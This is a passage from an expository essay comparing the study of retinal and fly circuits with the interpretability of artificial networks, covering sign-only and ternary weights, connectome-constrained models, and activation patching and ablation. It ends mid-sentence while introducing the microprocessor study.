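Suppose cells A and B measure the brightness of two neighbouring patches of an image, and both connect to one output cell. If both weights are +1, the output is A + B, the total brightness. If the weights are +1 and −1, the output is A − B, a simple measure of contrast. When both patches have brightness 5, the first circuit gives 10 and the second gives 0. When A is 10 and B is 0, both give 10. Only the second circuit can detect an edge, although both have the same wiring.

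Ten connections of unknown sign allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible circuits. Dale's law, which many neurons follow, can reduce this number. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) gives a simple form of the law, in which a neuron releases either glutamate, which excites, or GABA, which inhibits. If the ten connections come from three cells, and each cell has one sign, only 2³, or 8, circuits remain, but the law rules out none if each connection comes from a different cell. It helps most in large maps, where each cell makes many connections. If all cells of one type share a sign, there are at most as many unknown signs as cell types, and the mouse retina has only about 130 types.

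The rule that all of a neuron's outputs have the same sign fails at the cone. Applied to one cone and its twelve bipolar cells, it allows only two circuits, one in which all twelve connections excite and one in which all twelve inhibit, and both are wrong. The AII cell also breaks the rule. It inhibits OFF bipolar cells with glycine but passes its own excitation to ON bipolar cells through gap junctions. In the retina, researchers therefore have to assign a sign to each pair of connected cell types. This makes the list of signs longer but still finite, and physiologists have filled in a good part of it. Missing signs are a gap in a retinal map, but further experiments can close it.

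Timing adds uncertainty even when every sign is known. Suppose A lies to the left of B, and each sends one brief pulse when a spot of light passes over it. A moving spot then triggers the two pulses 50 milliseconds apart. The output cell responds if its total input at any moment exceeds a threshold. The table shows its response to a spot moving in each direction.

| Weight of A | Weight of B | Delay on A | Threshold | Left to right | Right to left |
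|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | None | 0.5 | Responds | Responds |
| −1 | +1 | 50 ms | 0.5 | Silent | Responds |
| +1 | +1 | 50 ms | 0.5 | Responds | Responds |
| +1 | +1 | 50 ms | 1.5 | Responds | Silent |

In the top row, the inhibitory pulse from A and the excitatory pulse from B never coincide, so the output cell always responds. Adding a delay to A is enough to make the cell selective for direction. A spot moving right then sends both pulses to the cell together, and they cancel. A spot moving left reaches B first, and the inhibition arrives 100 milliseconds too late to stop the response.

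All four circuits have the same wiring. In the bottom two rows, both inputs are excitatory, and the cell now prefers the opposite direction, but only if the threshold is too high for a single pulse to reach. Researchers proposed this arrangement for the spokes of starburst cells.

### The same terms in an artificial network

In an artificial network, all these terms are either written down or absent. The weights give the sign and strength of each connection, and the code specifies the response curve. Most networks compute their layers in a fixed order, so there are no delays or time constants to measure, and no current leaks between neighbouring units. Some designs let one part of the network change how much another part counts, as attention does in language models. This is a little like chemical modulation, but the rule for it is also in the code.

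Whittington and Dorrell argue that surprisingly few biological details determine which algorithm a brain uses. They point out that models made only of simple units and weights, with no ion channels, branching dendrites or Dale's law, have predicted the responses of single neurons in several brain areas. They suspect that transmitters and neuromodulation affect how a brain carries out an algorithm more than which algorithm it uses.

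They also call their thesis "a long way from substantiated" and name vision as an area needing much more work. Their argument starts from the task and a network trained on it, whereas someone with a connectome starts from the wiring. The models they praise all have signed weights of various sizes, so their success is not evidence that a map without signs would be enough.

In artificial networks, researchers can test more directly which terms matter by discarding part of the information in the weights and seeing what still works.

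### Networks without exact magnitudes

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou, Lan and colleagues ran early tests of this kind on small image classifiers. They built on a procedure that trains a network, deletes the smallest weights, resets the others to their random starting values and trains again. The list of weights to keep, called a mask, contains about as much information as a connectome. A network pruned in this way trains well from its original starting values but poorly from new random ones. Zhou and colleagues traced this difference to the signs of the starting values. The network still trained well when they gave every remaining weight in a layer the same size, as long as each weight kept its original sign.

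They then tested networks without training the weights. An untrained network recognizes handwritten digits at chance, about 10% of the time. When they deleted the weights that had ended up small in a trained copy and left the others at their random starting values, accuracy rose to nearly 40%. It reached 80% when they favoured keeping weights whose starting sign matched their sign in the trained copy, and 86% when they also made the remaining weights in each layer equal in size.

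The best results came from training the mask while keeping the weights frozen. With equal magnitudes and one scaling factor per layer, this method scored 98.0% on the digits, compared with 97.7% for a network with normally trained weights. On small colour photographs, the network with the most layers scored 76.5% with this method and 78.3% with normally trained weights.

The signs in these networks were random but fixed before training began, and training then selected the connections whose signs happened to be useful. The mask therefore works only in combination with those signs. There is no reason to expect the same mask to recognize anything with a fresh set of random signs, so this result doesn't prove that wiring is enough. Someone who had only the mask would be in the same position as an anatomist with a connectome.

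A larger experiment separates the two kinds of information more cleanly. In *Sign-In to the Lottery*, Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) took a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, from which a pruning method had removed 90% of the weights. It classified 74.7% of test images correctly. They kept its mask and gave the network a new start in different ways, then trained it again:

| Starting point, with the learned mask | Accuracy after retraining |
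|---|---|
| Learned signs, random magnitudes | 74.9% |
| Learned magnitudes, random signs | 70.9% |
| Random signs and magnitudes | 70.6% |

Knowing the signs recovered everything, and the magnitudes made a difference of 0.3 points. Two other pruning methods gave similar results. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) likewise reports that a network given a mask with signs and any random starting magnitudes performs about as well as the unpruned network until roughly 90% of the weights are removed.

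But ResNet-50 was retrained after its magnitudes were scrambled, so training could restore whatever magnitudes the network needed. The result shows that good magnitudes are easy to find through training, while good signs are difficult to find. Testing whether a finished network can do without exact magnitudes requires running it without them and without retraining.

### Language models with weights of −1, 0 and +1

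*BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model of this kind, with about two billion weights. Nearly all of them are ternary, meaning −1, 0 or +1. Training keeps a full-precision copy of the weights, but the model uses rounded values each time it processes text. To round a block of weights, the method divides them by their average size, ignoring sign, then rounds each to the nearest whole number and sets anything beyond ±1 to the nearer of −1 and +1. Take the weights 0.9, −0.1, −0.6 and 0.4. Dividing by their average size, 0.5, gives 1.8, −0.2, −1.2 and 0.8, which become 1, 0, −1 and 1, so the weights that started as 0.9 and 0.4 are now the same. During training, small adjustments build up in the full-precision copy until a weight crosses a rounding boundary and its rounded value changes. The finished model does not use that copy.

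The ternary model averaged 54.2 across a set of standard tests. The best of five ordinary models of similar size averaged 55.2, and the others averaged between 42 and 49. The ternary model was slightly better than the best ordinary one at school mathematics and clearly worse on a broad test of knowledge (53 against 60).

A model like this is close to a signed wiring diagram. For each pair of units in neighbouring layers, it records an excitatory connection, an inhibitory one or none. The match is not exact, because the values that pass between units still have 8 bits of precision and some parts of the model are not ternary. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) describes another model whose table of word representations stays at 16 bits, which raises the average for the whole file to 6.5 bits per weight, compared with about 1.6 for a purely ternary one.

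PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf* describes a later model, from July 2026, with 27 billion ternary weights, including those for its word representations. The model averages 80.5 on 15 tests, compared with 85.1 for the ordinary model PrismML derived it from. Each group of 128 weights shares a scale factor, so the model still has more than 200 million magnitudes.

PrismML also made a version without zeros, in which every weight is −1 or +1. *Announcing Bonsai 27B* reports that it averages 76.1. A connectome of that model would be useless, since every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Apart from the scale factors, everything its language network learned is in the signs.

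Magnitudes may still matter in a network that was free to use them. BitNet was restricted to signs and zeros from the start, and training found a set of them that works without exact magnitudes. Rounding an ordinary model's weights after training tends to do more damage. *Scaling Post-Training Ternarisation to Qwen3-8B* (2026) reports that converting a finished model lowered its average accuracy from 72.4% to 64.6% and its score on a broad knowledge test by almost 15 points. In a comparison by Ma and colleagues, their model scored 60.7, while a ternary conversion of Llama 3 with four times as many weights scored 49.8. *CAT-Q* (2026) attributes "serious information loss" to direct rounding and uses a small set of sample texts to adjust the weights as it converts them.

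PrismML's model is a partial exception, because it was converted from an ordinary model and lost only about five points. But a careful conversion can change the signs of many weights and which weights are zero, so the result does not show that the original magnitudes were unimportant.

Test scores may also miss some of the damage. *Linger and Lose* (2026) trained small models on made-up biographies to measure how many facts they could store. Ternary models could lose more than half of this capacity while their usual test scores hardly changed. The training schedule caused this loss, so the ternary weights themselves are probably not responsible.

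The retina is more like an ordinary model whose weights are rounded after training. Nothing in its development required it to work with synapses of equal strength, and the steady number of synapses on AII cells suggests that strength matters there. A signed map of the retina would therefore be a big improvement on an unsigned one, but it might still predict the wrong responses.

### Are ternary networks easier to explain?

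A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *supposing the 1bit llm paper pans out* predicted that ternary weights would be a boon for mechanistic interpretability because they are easier to interpret than arbitrary numbers. The commenter expected them to remove "one layer of complexity", not to solve the problem completely.

There seems to have been only one direct test. Li (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, trained very small models to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Researchers already knew that an ordinary network does this by representing the numbers as rotations and combining the angles. Li hoped that restricting the weights would push a network towards one of the task's simple step-by-step solutions. Instead, the networks with two-valued and three-valued weights learned a method similar to the ordinary network's,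 which also relied on a few frequencies. Their internal patterns were noisier, especially in the two-valued network, which made them harder to interpret.

This evidence is weak. Li used a toy task, left the input and output layers unrestricted, used methods developed on ordinary networks, and could not establish exactly which algorithm the restricted networks had learned. Li's general argument does apply to larger models, though. An ordinary network can also use only the weights −1, 0 and +1, so the restriction does not make any new algorithm available. In both cases, the same kind of training, by small adjustments, determines which algorithm the network learns.

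The ternary language models are an awkward case for the argument from the retina. They are nearly complete signed wiring diagrams, with a known response curve and no hidden delays, and anyone can download and run one. Yet they remain mostly unexplained, like other large models, so missing facts about the connections are not what prevents an explanation here.

Rounding weights helps when the reader already knows what the inputs are. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) works with small networks whose inputs have names. A unit with weights of 0.80 for "ball", −0.65 for "green" and 0.15 for "heavy" is hard to interpret, but rounding the weights to 1, −1 and 0 gives "a ball that is not green". In a language model, most units take their input from other units whose meaning is unknown, so a weight of exactly 1 is no more informative than a weight of 0.8. The size of a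 weight is also partly arbitrary, since in many networks one can double the weights into a unit and halve those out of it without changing the result.

The number of connections probably matters more than the precision of each one. Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026), in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, found that zeros made up at most 51.5% of the weights in 29 ternary models. At that level, a unit with 2,000 possible inputs would still have about 1,000 connections, each with a sign. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) instead forced most weights to be zero and let the rest take any size. Each unit then had only a few connections, and the circuits for simple tasks became small enough to follow by hand, but the models became less capable. Ternary models may tolerate such pruning better than ordinary ones. In *Sparse-BitNet* (2026), removing half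 the weights in a regular pattern made a ternary model 5.7% worse and an ordinary one 18.8% worse. Nobody appears to have checked whether a model that is both ternary and very sparse is easier to explain.

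## Models that fill in what a wiring diagram omits

A researcher who knows a circuit's wiring but not the strength or speed of its connections can try to work out the missing values. The usual method is to build a computer model with the known wiring, set the unknown values at random, and train the model like an artificial network until it performs a task that the real circuit performs. If the missing values are what left the retina's function undetermined, a model that fills them in should predict how the real cells respond.

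The best tests so far come from the fruit fly. Its optic lobes, the parts of the brain just behind the eyes, do much of the visual processing that the retina does in mammals. Anatomists have mapped them completely, and physiologists have recorded from many of their cell types.

### The fly's motion circuits

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled 64 cell types in the pathways that detect motion. A fly's eye is a grid of small lenses with nearly the same set of cells behind each one, so the team could combine several local maps into one circuit and repeat it across 721 columns. The model has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections.

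The model has only 734 unknown values, because cells of the same type share theirs. Each type has one time constant and one resting voltage. Each pair of connected types has one value for the strength of a single synapse, which the model multiplies by the number of synapses to get the weight, so ten synapses from one type onto another are exactly twice as strong as five. Without the wiring diagram, the team would have had to fit well over a million values.

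The model used measured connectivity and a sign for every connection, which came from separate data on the transmitters and receptors that each cell type makes. The paper's description of its predictions as based only on measured connectivity is therefore slightly overstated. The model left out electrical coupling and neuromodulation.

The team trained the model on clips from *Sintel*, an animated film, adjusting the unknown values until the model could estimate how each part of the picture was moving. A small second network converted the circuit's activity into this estimate. Detecting motion requires comparing the present with the past, so the second network could not do it alone, because it received only the circuit's current activity. The training used no recordings from real neurons.

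The team trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Physiologists already knew whether 32 of the cell types prefer brightening or darkening. The median prediction of the ten models was right for all 32, and the best model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones, and that their input cells have no preferred direction. Some predictions were wrong, such as the best group of models' prediction that a brief flash excites a cell called Tm4, which it actually inhibits.

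The team could read every value in the model, so they could also find out how its T4 cells detect direction. Each cell gets fast excitation from the middle of its patch of the image and delayed inhibition from one side. An edge moving in the null direction crosses the inhibitory side first, so the inhibition arrives together with the excitation and cancels it. An edge moving in the preferred direction reaches that side last, so the inhibition arrives too late to cancel the excitation. This agrees with earlier recordings from T4 cells. The model also predicts that T4 cells with the same preferred direction excite one another, which would strengthen their response when the whole scene moves.

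The team then withheld information to see which facts the predictions depended on. With the full wiring but random values for the unknowns, the model could predict which cells prefer brightening, but it predicted direction poorly. With the connections between individual cells but no synapse counts, a trained model could predict that T4 and T5 cells are selective for direction, but not which direction each prefers. Predictions about brightening and darkening were accurate whenever the model had the measured signs. A model that had the connections between cell types but not between individual cells predicted activity poorly even after training.

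More facts therefore led to better predictions, as one would expect if the function of such circuits is unknown because facts are missing. But one of those facts was the training task, which the team chose because physiologists had long known that these pathways detect motion. For many cells in the mammalian retina, nobody knows what the task should be.

### One wiring diagram, several solutions

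The 50 models had the same wiring, signs and task, but they did not all converge on the same solution. They fell into three groups based on their T4c cells, which prefer upward motion in real flies. These cells preferred upward motion in the first group, preferred downward motion in the second, and had no preference in the third. The groups' average errors on the training task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. The group that matched real flies had the lowest error, but it was less than half a percent below that of the group with the opposite preference.

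The groups differed in the preferences of Mi4 and Mi9, two cell types that inhibit T4 cells. In real flies, Mi4 prefers brightening and Mi9 prefers darkening, but these preferences were reversed in the models whose T4c cells preferred downward motion. Anyone who had recorded from a T4c cell and found that it prefers upward motion could therefore discard the wrong models and correctly predict the preferences of Mi4 and Mi9 without recording from either.

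The same holds for the two-input motion circuit described earlier. When input A is delayed, the output cell prefers leftward motion if A inhibits it, and rightward motion if A excites it and the threshold is high enough. Recording the cell's preferred direction is therefore enough to determine whether A is excitatory or inhibitory.

*Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* summarizes theoretical work that makes this point more generally. A fixed wiring diagram usually allows many patterns of activity, but recordings from a small subset of the neurons can determine which one is correct. Theorists use an artificial network as a "teacher" and build a "student" with the same wiring but unknown single-neuron properties. They train the student to match a few of the teacher's neurons, then check whether it also matches the rest. Two of the teachers had wiring from real flies,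 one from a circuit that controls movement in larvae and the other from the circuit that tracks heading in adults.

Recordings from a small number of neurons were enough to predict the activity of the others well above chance. The number needed depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, and a larger network did not need more recordings if its activity was no more varied. When the student model did not have the wiring, matching the recorded neurons did not help it predict the others.

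By this measure, the retina may be difficult to model, because cells that respond to different parts of a scene can vary almost independently. Sharing parameter values within each cell type, as Lappalainen and colleagues did, should make it easier.

Sparse wiring also helps. Lappalainen and colleagues trained artificial networks to recognize handwritten digits, then tried to recover each network's activity from its connections and its task. The median correlation between real and recovered activity was 0.85 when the networks had 10% of all possible connections, and 0.38 when they had 80%. A missing connection is a weight known to be zero, so a sparse map leaves fewer values to guess. When they added rough estimates of connection strength, the correlation was above 0.9 however dense the wiring was. The fly model probably falls between the conditions with and without these estimates, because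 synapse counts give the relative strength of connections between the same two cell types but not their absolute strength.

### Predicting function by reading the map

In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) worked directly from the map, without training a model. Anatomists had sorted all roughly 40,000 neurons in a fly's optic lobe into types, but physiologists had recorded visual responses from fewer than 20% of the 200 or more types found only there. Nobody had reported a recording from Dm3 cells, which come in three types, each with branches that point in a different direction.

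The strongest input to Dm3 cells comes from Tm1 cells. There is one Tm1 cell for each lens of the eye, and earlier recordings had shown that each responds to a spot about one lens wide. For every Dm3 cell, Seung mapped the Tm1 cells that contacted it and counted their synapses. The mapped inputs formed a short strip, typically about four times as long as it was wide, and the strips of the three Dm3 types lay along the three axes of the hexagonal grid of lenses. If a Dm3 cell adds up its inputs, a dark line along its strip should drive it most strongly. Seung therefore predicted that Dm3 cells detect the orientation of dark lines and edges.

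The connections between the cells fit this idea. Dm3 cells are probably inhibitory, and each type connects mostly to the other two types rather than to its own. A cell that detects one orientation would therefore suppress the cells that detect the others, which should make all of them more selective. Theorists proposed the same arrangement for the mammalian visual cortex more than fifty years ago.

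Recordings have since confirmed the prediction. In *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*, Currier and Clandinin (2025) recorded the visual responses of 43 fly cell types and compared them with predictions from the connectome. The predictions of orientation tuning were accurate. The review *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026) cites these recordings as verifying Seung's hypothesis about Dm3. The test came within a year of the prediction, whereas the mouse ganglion cell gc31-56 has gone untested for thirteen years.

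Other predictions failed, because the spread of a cell's branches was a poor guide to the size of its receptive field, the part of the scene that affects it. *Testing the power and limitations of predictive connectomics* (Currier, 2025) covers a larger set of more than 90 cell types. The connectome was a good guide to their preferred orientations, colours and directions of motion. But although cells with similar responses tended to have similar wiring, the reverse was not reliably true.

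Currier also found that adding up a cell's inputs, weighted by their connections, described its response poorly. The strongest inputs had more influence than their share of the connections would suggest. This is a problem for Seung's method, which assumes simple addition, but its predictions of orientation may still hold because all the inputs to a Dm3 cell lie along the same line. It may be less of a problem for the model by Lappalainen and colleagues, which can make one cell type's synapses stronger than another's.

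Kyllmann and Keesey describe several other successes in the fly. A model built from the wiring predicted that cells need feedback connections to respond to particular hues, and genetic experiments that disrupted this feedback confirmed the prediction. Another group noticed that eight neurons contact the giant fibres, which trigger the fly's escape, and predicted that these neurons influence the escape. Activating them with light made the giant fibres easier to excite. Kyllmann and Keesey still judge that the connectome has been "necessary but rarely sufficient" for working out how a circuit computes. The information they list as missing from it is much the same as what the retinal connectome lacks.

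### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* seems to be a counterexample. It has only about 300 neurons, and anatomists published their wiring in 1986. Yet models based on this map have predicted the worm's neural activity badly. Cells cut off at the edge of a block of tissue might explain such failures in the retina, but they cannot in the worm, because its map covers the whole nervous system.

The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* describes the most thorough test, which Andrew Leifer's team at Princeton published in 2023. The team stimulated neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering two thirds of all possible pairs and averaging the results from 113 genetically identical worms. Neurons joined directly by a synapse were likely to respond to each other, and the chance fell as the path between them crossed more synapses. But a model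 based on the connectome could not reproduce how signals spread, and many neurons responded to cells they had no anatomical connection with.

The team suspected neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that one cell releases and others detect at a distance. They chose pairs of neurons that seemed likely to communicate this way and tested them in mutant worms that cannot release the molecules properly, and the responses fell. Another map published in 2023 suggests that the average worm neuron has more neuropeptide links than synaptic ones. An electron microscope does not show neuropeptide links as connections, so a wiring diagram made from its images omits them.

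Leifer's team later tried a different model that kept the worm's wiring, and trained it on part of the recorded activity to predict the rest. This time it worked, even for many pairs of neurons with no synapse between them, apparently because signals can take long and complicated routes through other cells. The model did poorly when the team scrambled the wiring or no longer required the model to follow it. Signals outside the synapses may therefore matter less overall than the 2023 results suggested, although they could still be important for particular pairs. Differences between individual worms may also hide some of these signals' effect.

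This supports the view that the worm's map failed because it lacked the values that go with its wiring, but it also gives some support to the opposite view. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who was not involved, pointed out to The Transmitter that only the model "knows" where the causes lie. The team can now predict many responses, but each prediction may depend on dozens of routes through the network, and nobody has given a short description of those routes. In the terms used for the retina, less of the worm's function is now unfixed, but much of it is still unexplained.

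### Networks trained on retinal responses

In *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023) built a model from neural responses, without the wiring diagram that the fly and worm models start from. They recorded ganglion cells in salamander retinas during a 50-minute sequence of natural images. The image changed every second and jittered slightly in between, as images do on the retina during steady gaze. They then trained a small artificial network to predict the responses from the images.

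The network has three layers because signals in the retina pass through at least three strong thresholds. These occur at the output of bipolar cells, at the output of amacrine cells, and when ganglion cells fire. The first layer combines light across a patch of the image and over a few hundred milliseconds. The second combines the results across space, and the third adds everything up to give the firing rate of each ganglion cell. The first two layers have eight types of unit each, and every type is repeated across the whole image. The team found that using more than eight types barely improved the predictions.

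A ganglion cell's response to the same film varies from one showing to the next, which limits how accurate any model can be. On images not used in training, the network came close to this limit and did much better than models with a single stage of filtering. However, the team estimated the limit from only five to ten repeats, and more repeats would raise it.

The network also reproduced effects that physiologists had discovered with artificial stimuli, even though it was trained only on natural scenes. For example, when a moving bar suddenly reverses direction, many ganglion cells fire together. When a regular series of flashes stops, some ganglion cells fire when the next flash would have come. Networks trained on random flickering patterns did not reproduce this response to a missing flash.

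To test whether the network works like a retina on the inside, the team compared its units with 43 bipolar and amacrine cells, recorded in other retinas while they were shown a flickering checkerboard. They showed the network the same checkerboard and, for each cell, found which of the 16 types of unit had the most similar activity. The best matches were about as close as the best matches between one recorded cell and another. The team had trained the network only on the output of ganglion cells, so they had not directly trained the units to resemble bipolar or amacrine cells.

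This is impressive, but most of the recorded cells were OFF cells from earlier projects, so the result shows little about other cells. The units also tended to respond too strongly to the area around their patch. The team doesn't claim that the first layer consists of bipolar cells and the second of amacrine cells. The model has sixteen types of unit, far fewer than the interneuron types in a real retina, so some probably represent several types.

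Unlike the fly models, the retinal networks developed very similar units when trained from different random starting points. The units that most resembled real cells also tended to reappear in networks trained on different retinas. Training a model to match detailed recordings probably constrains it more than training it to perform a task.

Newer network models still do not fully predict the retina's responses. A shared software package first released in 2025 trains and compares such networks on recordings from mice, salamanders and marmosets. Networks trained on films captured 45 to 71% of the predictable variation in ganglion cell responses, depending on the recordings. The recordings differ in so many ways that nobody can yet tell how much of the remainder is due to flaws in the models.

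Such a network can still explain something about a cell. The package's developers searched a model of the mouse retina for the image that would most excite a W3 cell. Depending on where the search began, they got one of two opposite images, with light and dark areas swapped. Both were correct, because the cell responds to contrast within its patch, whichever areas are light and whichever are dark. The developers found this by checking how small changes to many different images would affect the cell.

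### Replacing one complex system with another

These networks are the closest thing yet to a perfect simulator of a retina, because researchers have full access to them. But *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (2019), written by people who build such networks, asks whether this work merely exchanges a biological circuit nobody understands for an artificial network nobody understands either. It also asks whether the network produces the right responses by the same means as the retina.

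The paper addresses this with a method for extracting short explanations from the network. The method uses attribution, which gives each internal unit a share of the credit for a response. One standard way to calculate a unit's share is to increase the stimulus from nothing to full strength in small steps, multiply the change in the unit's activity at each step by how sensitive the output is to that unit, and add up the products over all the steps.

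Suppose an output cell computes max(0, A − B − 2), and at full stimulus strength A is 10 and B is 6, so the output is 2. As the stimulus fades in, A − B rises steadily from 0 to 4. For the first half, A − B is below 2 and the output stays at zero, so neither unit gets any credit. In the second half, A rises by 5 and B by 3, so A's share is +5 and B's is −3, which add up to the output of 2.

In a retinal network, the same calculation shows which units produce a given response and which suppress it. The method then keeps only the few units that matter for that response, leaving a circuit small enough to describe in words. For several kinds of stimulus, the mechanisms extracted in the 2019 paper agreed with what physiologists already believed, and in one case the method suggested a new mechanism. The paper concludes more generally that the retina predicts what it will see and signals departures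 from those predictions.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied a similar analysis to their network. They too recovered existing explanations and generated new ones, including some for predictive effects that had not been explained before. They found that natural scenes activate a wider range of pathways through the network than random flicker does, which may be why networks trained on flicker missed some of the effects.

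When researchers had every weight of a model retina, they found short explanations fairly quickly. This is evidence against the idea that the retina would remain baffling even with complete facts. The evidence is limited because the network is much simpler than a retina and each explanation covers only one stimulus. A new mechanism found this way is only a hypothesis about the real retina until somebody tests it there.

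Some philosophers reply to the objection differently, arguing that a model can be opaque and still help people understand what it models. For example, a meteorologist might remove a mountain range from a weather simulation too large for anyone to follow in detail, run it again and find that a storm no longer forms. The meteorologist would have learned something about why the storm forms, provided that the simulated air behaves enough like real air. On this view, the evidence connecting the model to the world matters more than how well anyone understands the model's insides.

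In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) recorded about 75,000 neurons in one mouse as it watched films, then mapped the same tissue with an electron microscope. An artificial network trained on the recordings could predict how the neurons would respond to other films. Researchers used the network to compare what different neurons respond to. By combining these comparisons with the map, they found that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to one another, both within and between visual areas. They did not need to explain how the network works to find this simple rule.

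The evidence linking the network to the real retina includes the match between the network's units and real interneurons. The evidence is stronger for the fly, because each unit represents a cell type that physiologists can find and record. But the philosophers' reply helps only when the network is a model of something else, and with a language model, researchers want to explain the network itself.

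## Recording every unit and repeating every experiment

Researchers who want to explain a network itself can observe it far more completely than anyone can observe a retina. Full access guarantees only that they can see every activation on a given input. People who call a network fully observable may mean this, but they may also mean that they have watched it on all the inputs that matter, or that they know what each activation represents.

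Covering the inputs that matter is difficult because there are so many. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words could receive 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, different ten-word inputs. Trying them all at a trillion per second would take about 3 × 10²⁷ years. Most of these inputs are gibberish, but even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be ten billion sensible ten-word inputs and 10¹⁰⁰ hundred-word ones.

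Researchers therefore have to work with a sample. A random sample of a million inputs has about a 90% chance of missing a kind of input that occurs once in ten million, although a widely used model might receive it many times a day. If the sample misses it, a unit that responds only to that kind of input will seem to do nothing.

Recording a unit's activations exactly is not enough to determine what they represent. Comparing them across many inputs narrows down what the unit responds to, but because of superposition the unit may represent several unrelated things.

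### The retina in a dish

The retina is much easier to observe than most of the brain. A cortical neuron receives signals from many other regions, and experimenters control or record few of those signals. Nearly all of the retina's input is light, and the tissue keeps working for hours outside the eye. Physiologists can lay it flat in warm, oxygenated fluid, show it any images they like and record the signals it would have sent to the brain.

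Baden, Berens and colleagues (2016), in *The functional diversity of retinal ganglion cells in the mouse*, recorded 11,210 cells from 50 retinas. They loaded the cells with an activity-sensitive dye and scanned the ganglion cell layer, about 80 cells at a time. They showed the retinas flickering light of changing speed and contrast, bars moving in eight directions, random checkerboards, and alternating green and blue light. A program then grouped cells that responded alike.

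The survey found 32 groups of ganglion cells and 14 groups of amacrine cells that lie among them. The team thought there were probably closer to 40 types of ganglion cell, because some groups had too many cells to be a single type. The cells of one type usually cover the retina two or three times over, but one direction-selective group covered it 7.7 times, about right for four types that each prefer a different direction.

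The choice of stimuli affected these results. About 29% of the recorded cells were left out of every group, including most cells of one ganglion cell type that contains its own light-sensitive pigment, because those cells responded too weakly to the stimuli. When the team showed dark bars as well as bright ones, one of the groups proved more varied than it had seemed.

Recordings have since grown larger. *A very large-scale microelectrode array for cellular-resolution electrophysiology* describes a grid of electrodes that recorded the light responses of 1,750 retinal neurons at once. Gonschorek, Oesterle and colleagues (2026), in *A large-scale dataset of functional mouse ganglion cell layer responses*, combined nine years of recordings from 227 retinas and more than 80,000 cells.

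Most interneurons (the bipolar, horizontal and amacrine cells) are still missing from these recordings, because they lie in a different layer from the ganglion cells. Physiologists can record some of them, but not all of them at the same time as the ganglion cells they influence.

It is also hard to return to the same cell, because a retina in a dish will not survive until the following week. *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* partly gets around this with long-term imaging of the ends of ganglion cell axons in the mouse's brain. This method tracks the retina's output but does not show the circuits in the eye that produced it.

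Researchers also cannot repeat a retinal experiment exactly. Jouty, Hilgen and colleagues (2018), in *Non-parametric Physiological Classification of Retinal Ganglion Cells in the Mouse Retina*, found substantial differences between retinas. Gonschorek and colleagues trained a program to tell from a cell's responses which of two recording sessions it came from, when the same person had run both sessions on the same equipment. The program was typically right 55 to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the difference between sessions may come from the mice rather than the recording conditions. The microscope's laser also disturbs the retina by stimulating the photoreceptors, so the team let it scan for at least ten seconds before showing any images.

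An artificial network has none of these problems, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware.

### Drugs, light and patching

Physiologists can intervene in a retina too, but less precisely. One common drug mimics glutamate at the mGluR6 receptor, so it keeps ON bipolar cells quiet even in the light. Researchers can use it to find which responses depend on the ON pathway, but it affects every ON bipolar cell it reaches. Genetic silencing can be more selective if researchers can find a gene or combination of genes that is active in only one cell type.

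In the retina, the light that controls the chosen cells in optogenetics can also stimulate the photoreceptors. Physiologists can block the photoreceptors' signals with drugs, but then they cannot see how the chosen cells contribute to the retina's response to an image.

In an artificial network, a researcher can set any activation to any value. Ablation usually sets it to zero, while patching copies it from a run on a different input. Suppose a researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and saves every activation, then runs "The Colosseum is in the city of" with one activation replaced by its value from the first run. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that activation carried information about which landmark the sentence mentioned. Repeating this for other activations shows where the information travels. A physiologist can do something similar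 by injecting current into a retinal cell to replay an earlier response, but only for a few cells at a time.

Even with perfect control, ablating one unit at a time can mislead. Suppose units A and B both take the value 1 when a sentence is a question, and an output unit responds if A + B is at least 1. Removing either unit alone changes nothing because the other is enough, so someone who tested them separately would conclude that neither matters, although removing both destroys the behaviour. Researchers have found backup parts in language models, including some that take over only when another part fails. Ablating units in combination would reveal the backups, but a large network has far too many combinations to test.

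Ablation can also make an unimportant unit look essential. Suppose a unit's activation is always close to 10, and the next unit has a bias of −10 that cancels it. The first unit carries almost no information about the input, but setting it to zero leaves the next unit with an input of −10, far outside its usual range, and the network may fail. Setting the first unit to its average value would change almost nothing. Patching reduces this problem because it uses values that the network produces, though it can still combine them in ways that no input would.

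Ablations in animals can be just as puzzling. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster describes a team that imaged nearly every neuron in zebrafish larvae and then destroyed small groups of them with a laser. When the team destroyed part of an area that seemed important for swimming and posture, the fish swam more often.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried out the methods of neuroscience on a fully observable system, the MOS 6502 chip. The Apple I used this chip, and an early Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Another team had photographed the chip and mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors. A simulator built from this map gives the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording ran it for ten seconds on each of three games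 (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and treated each game as a behaviour.

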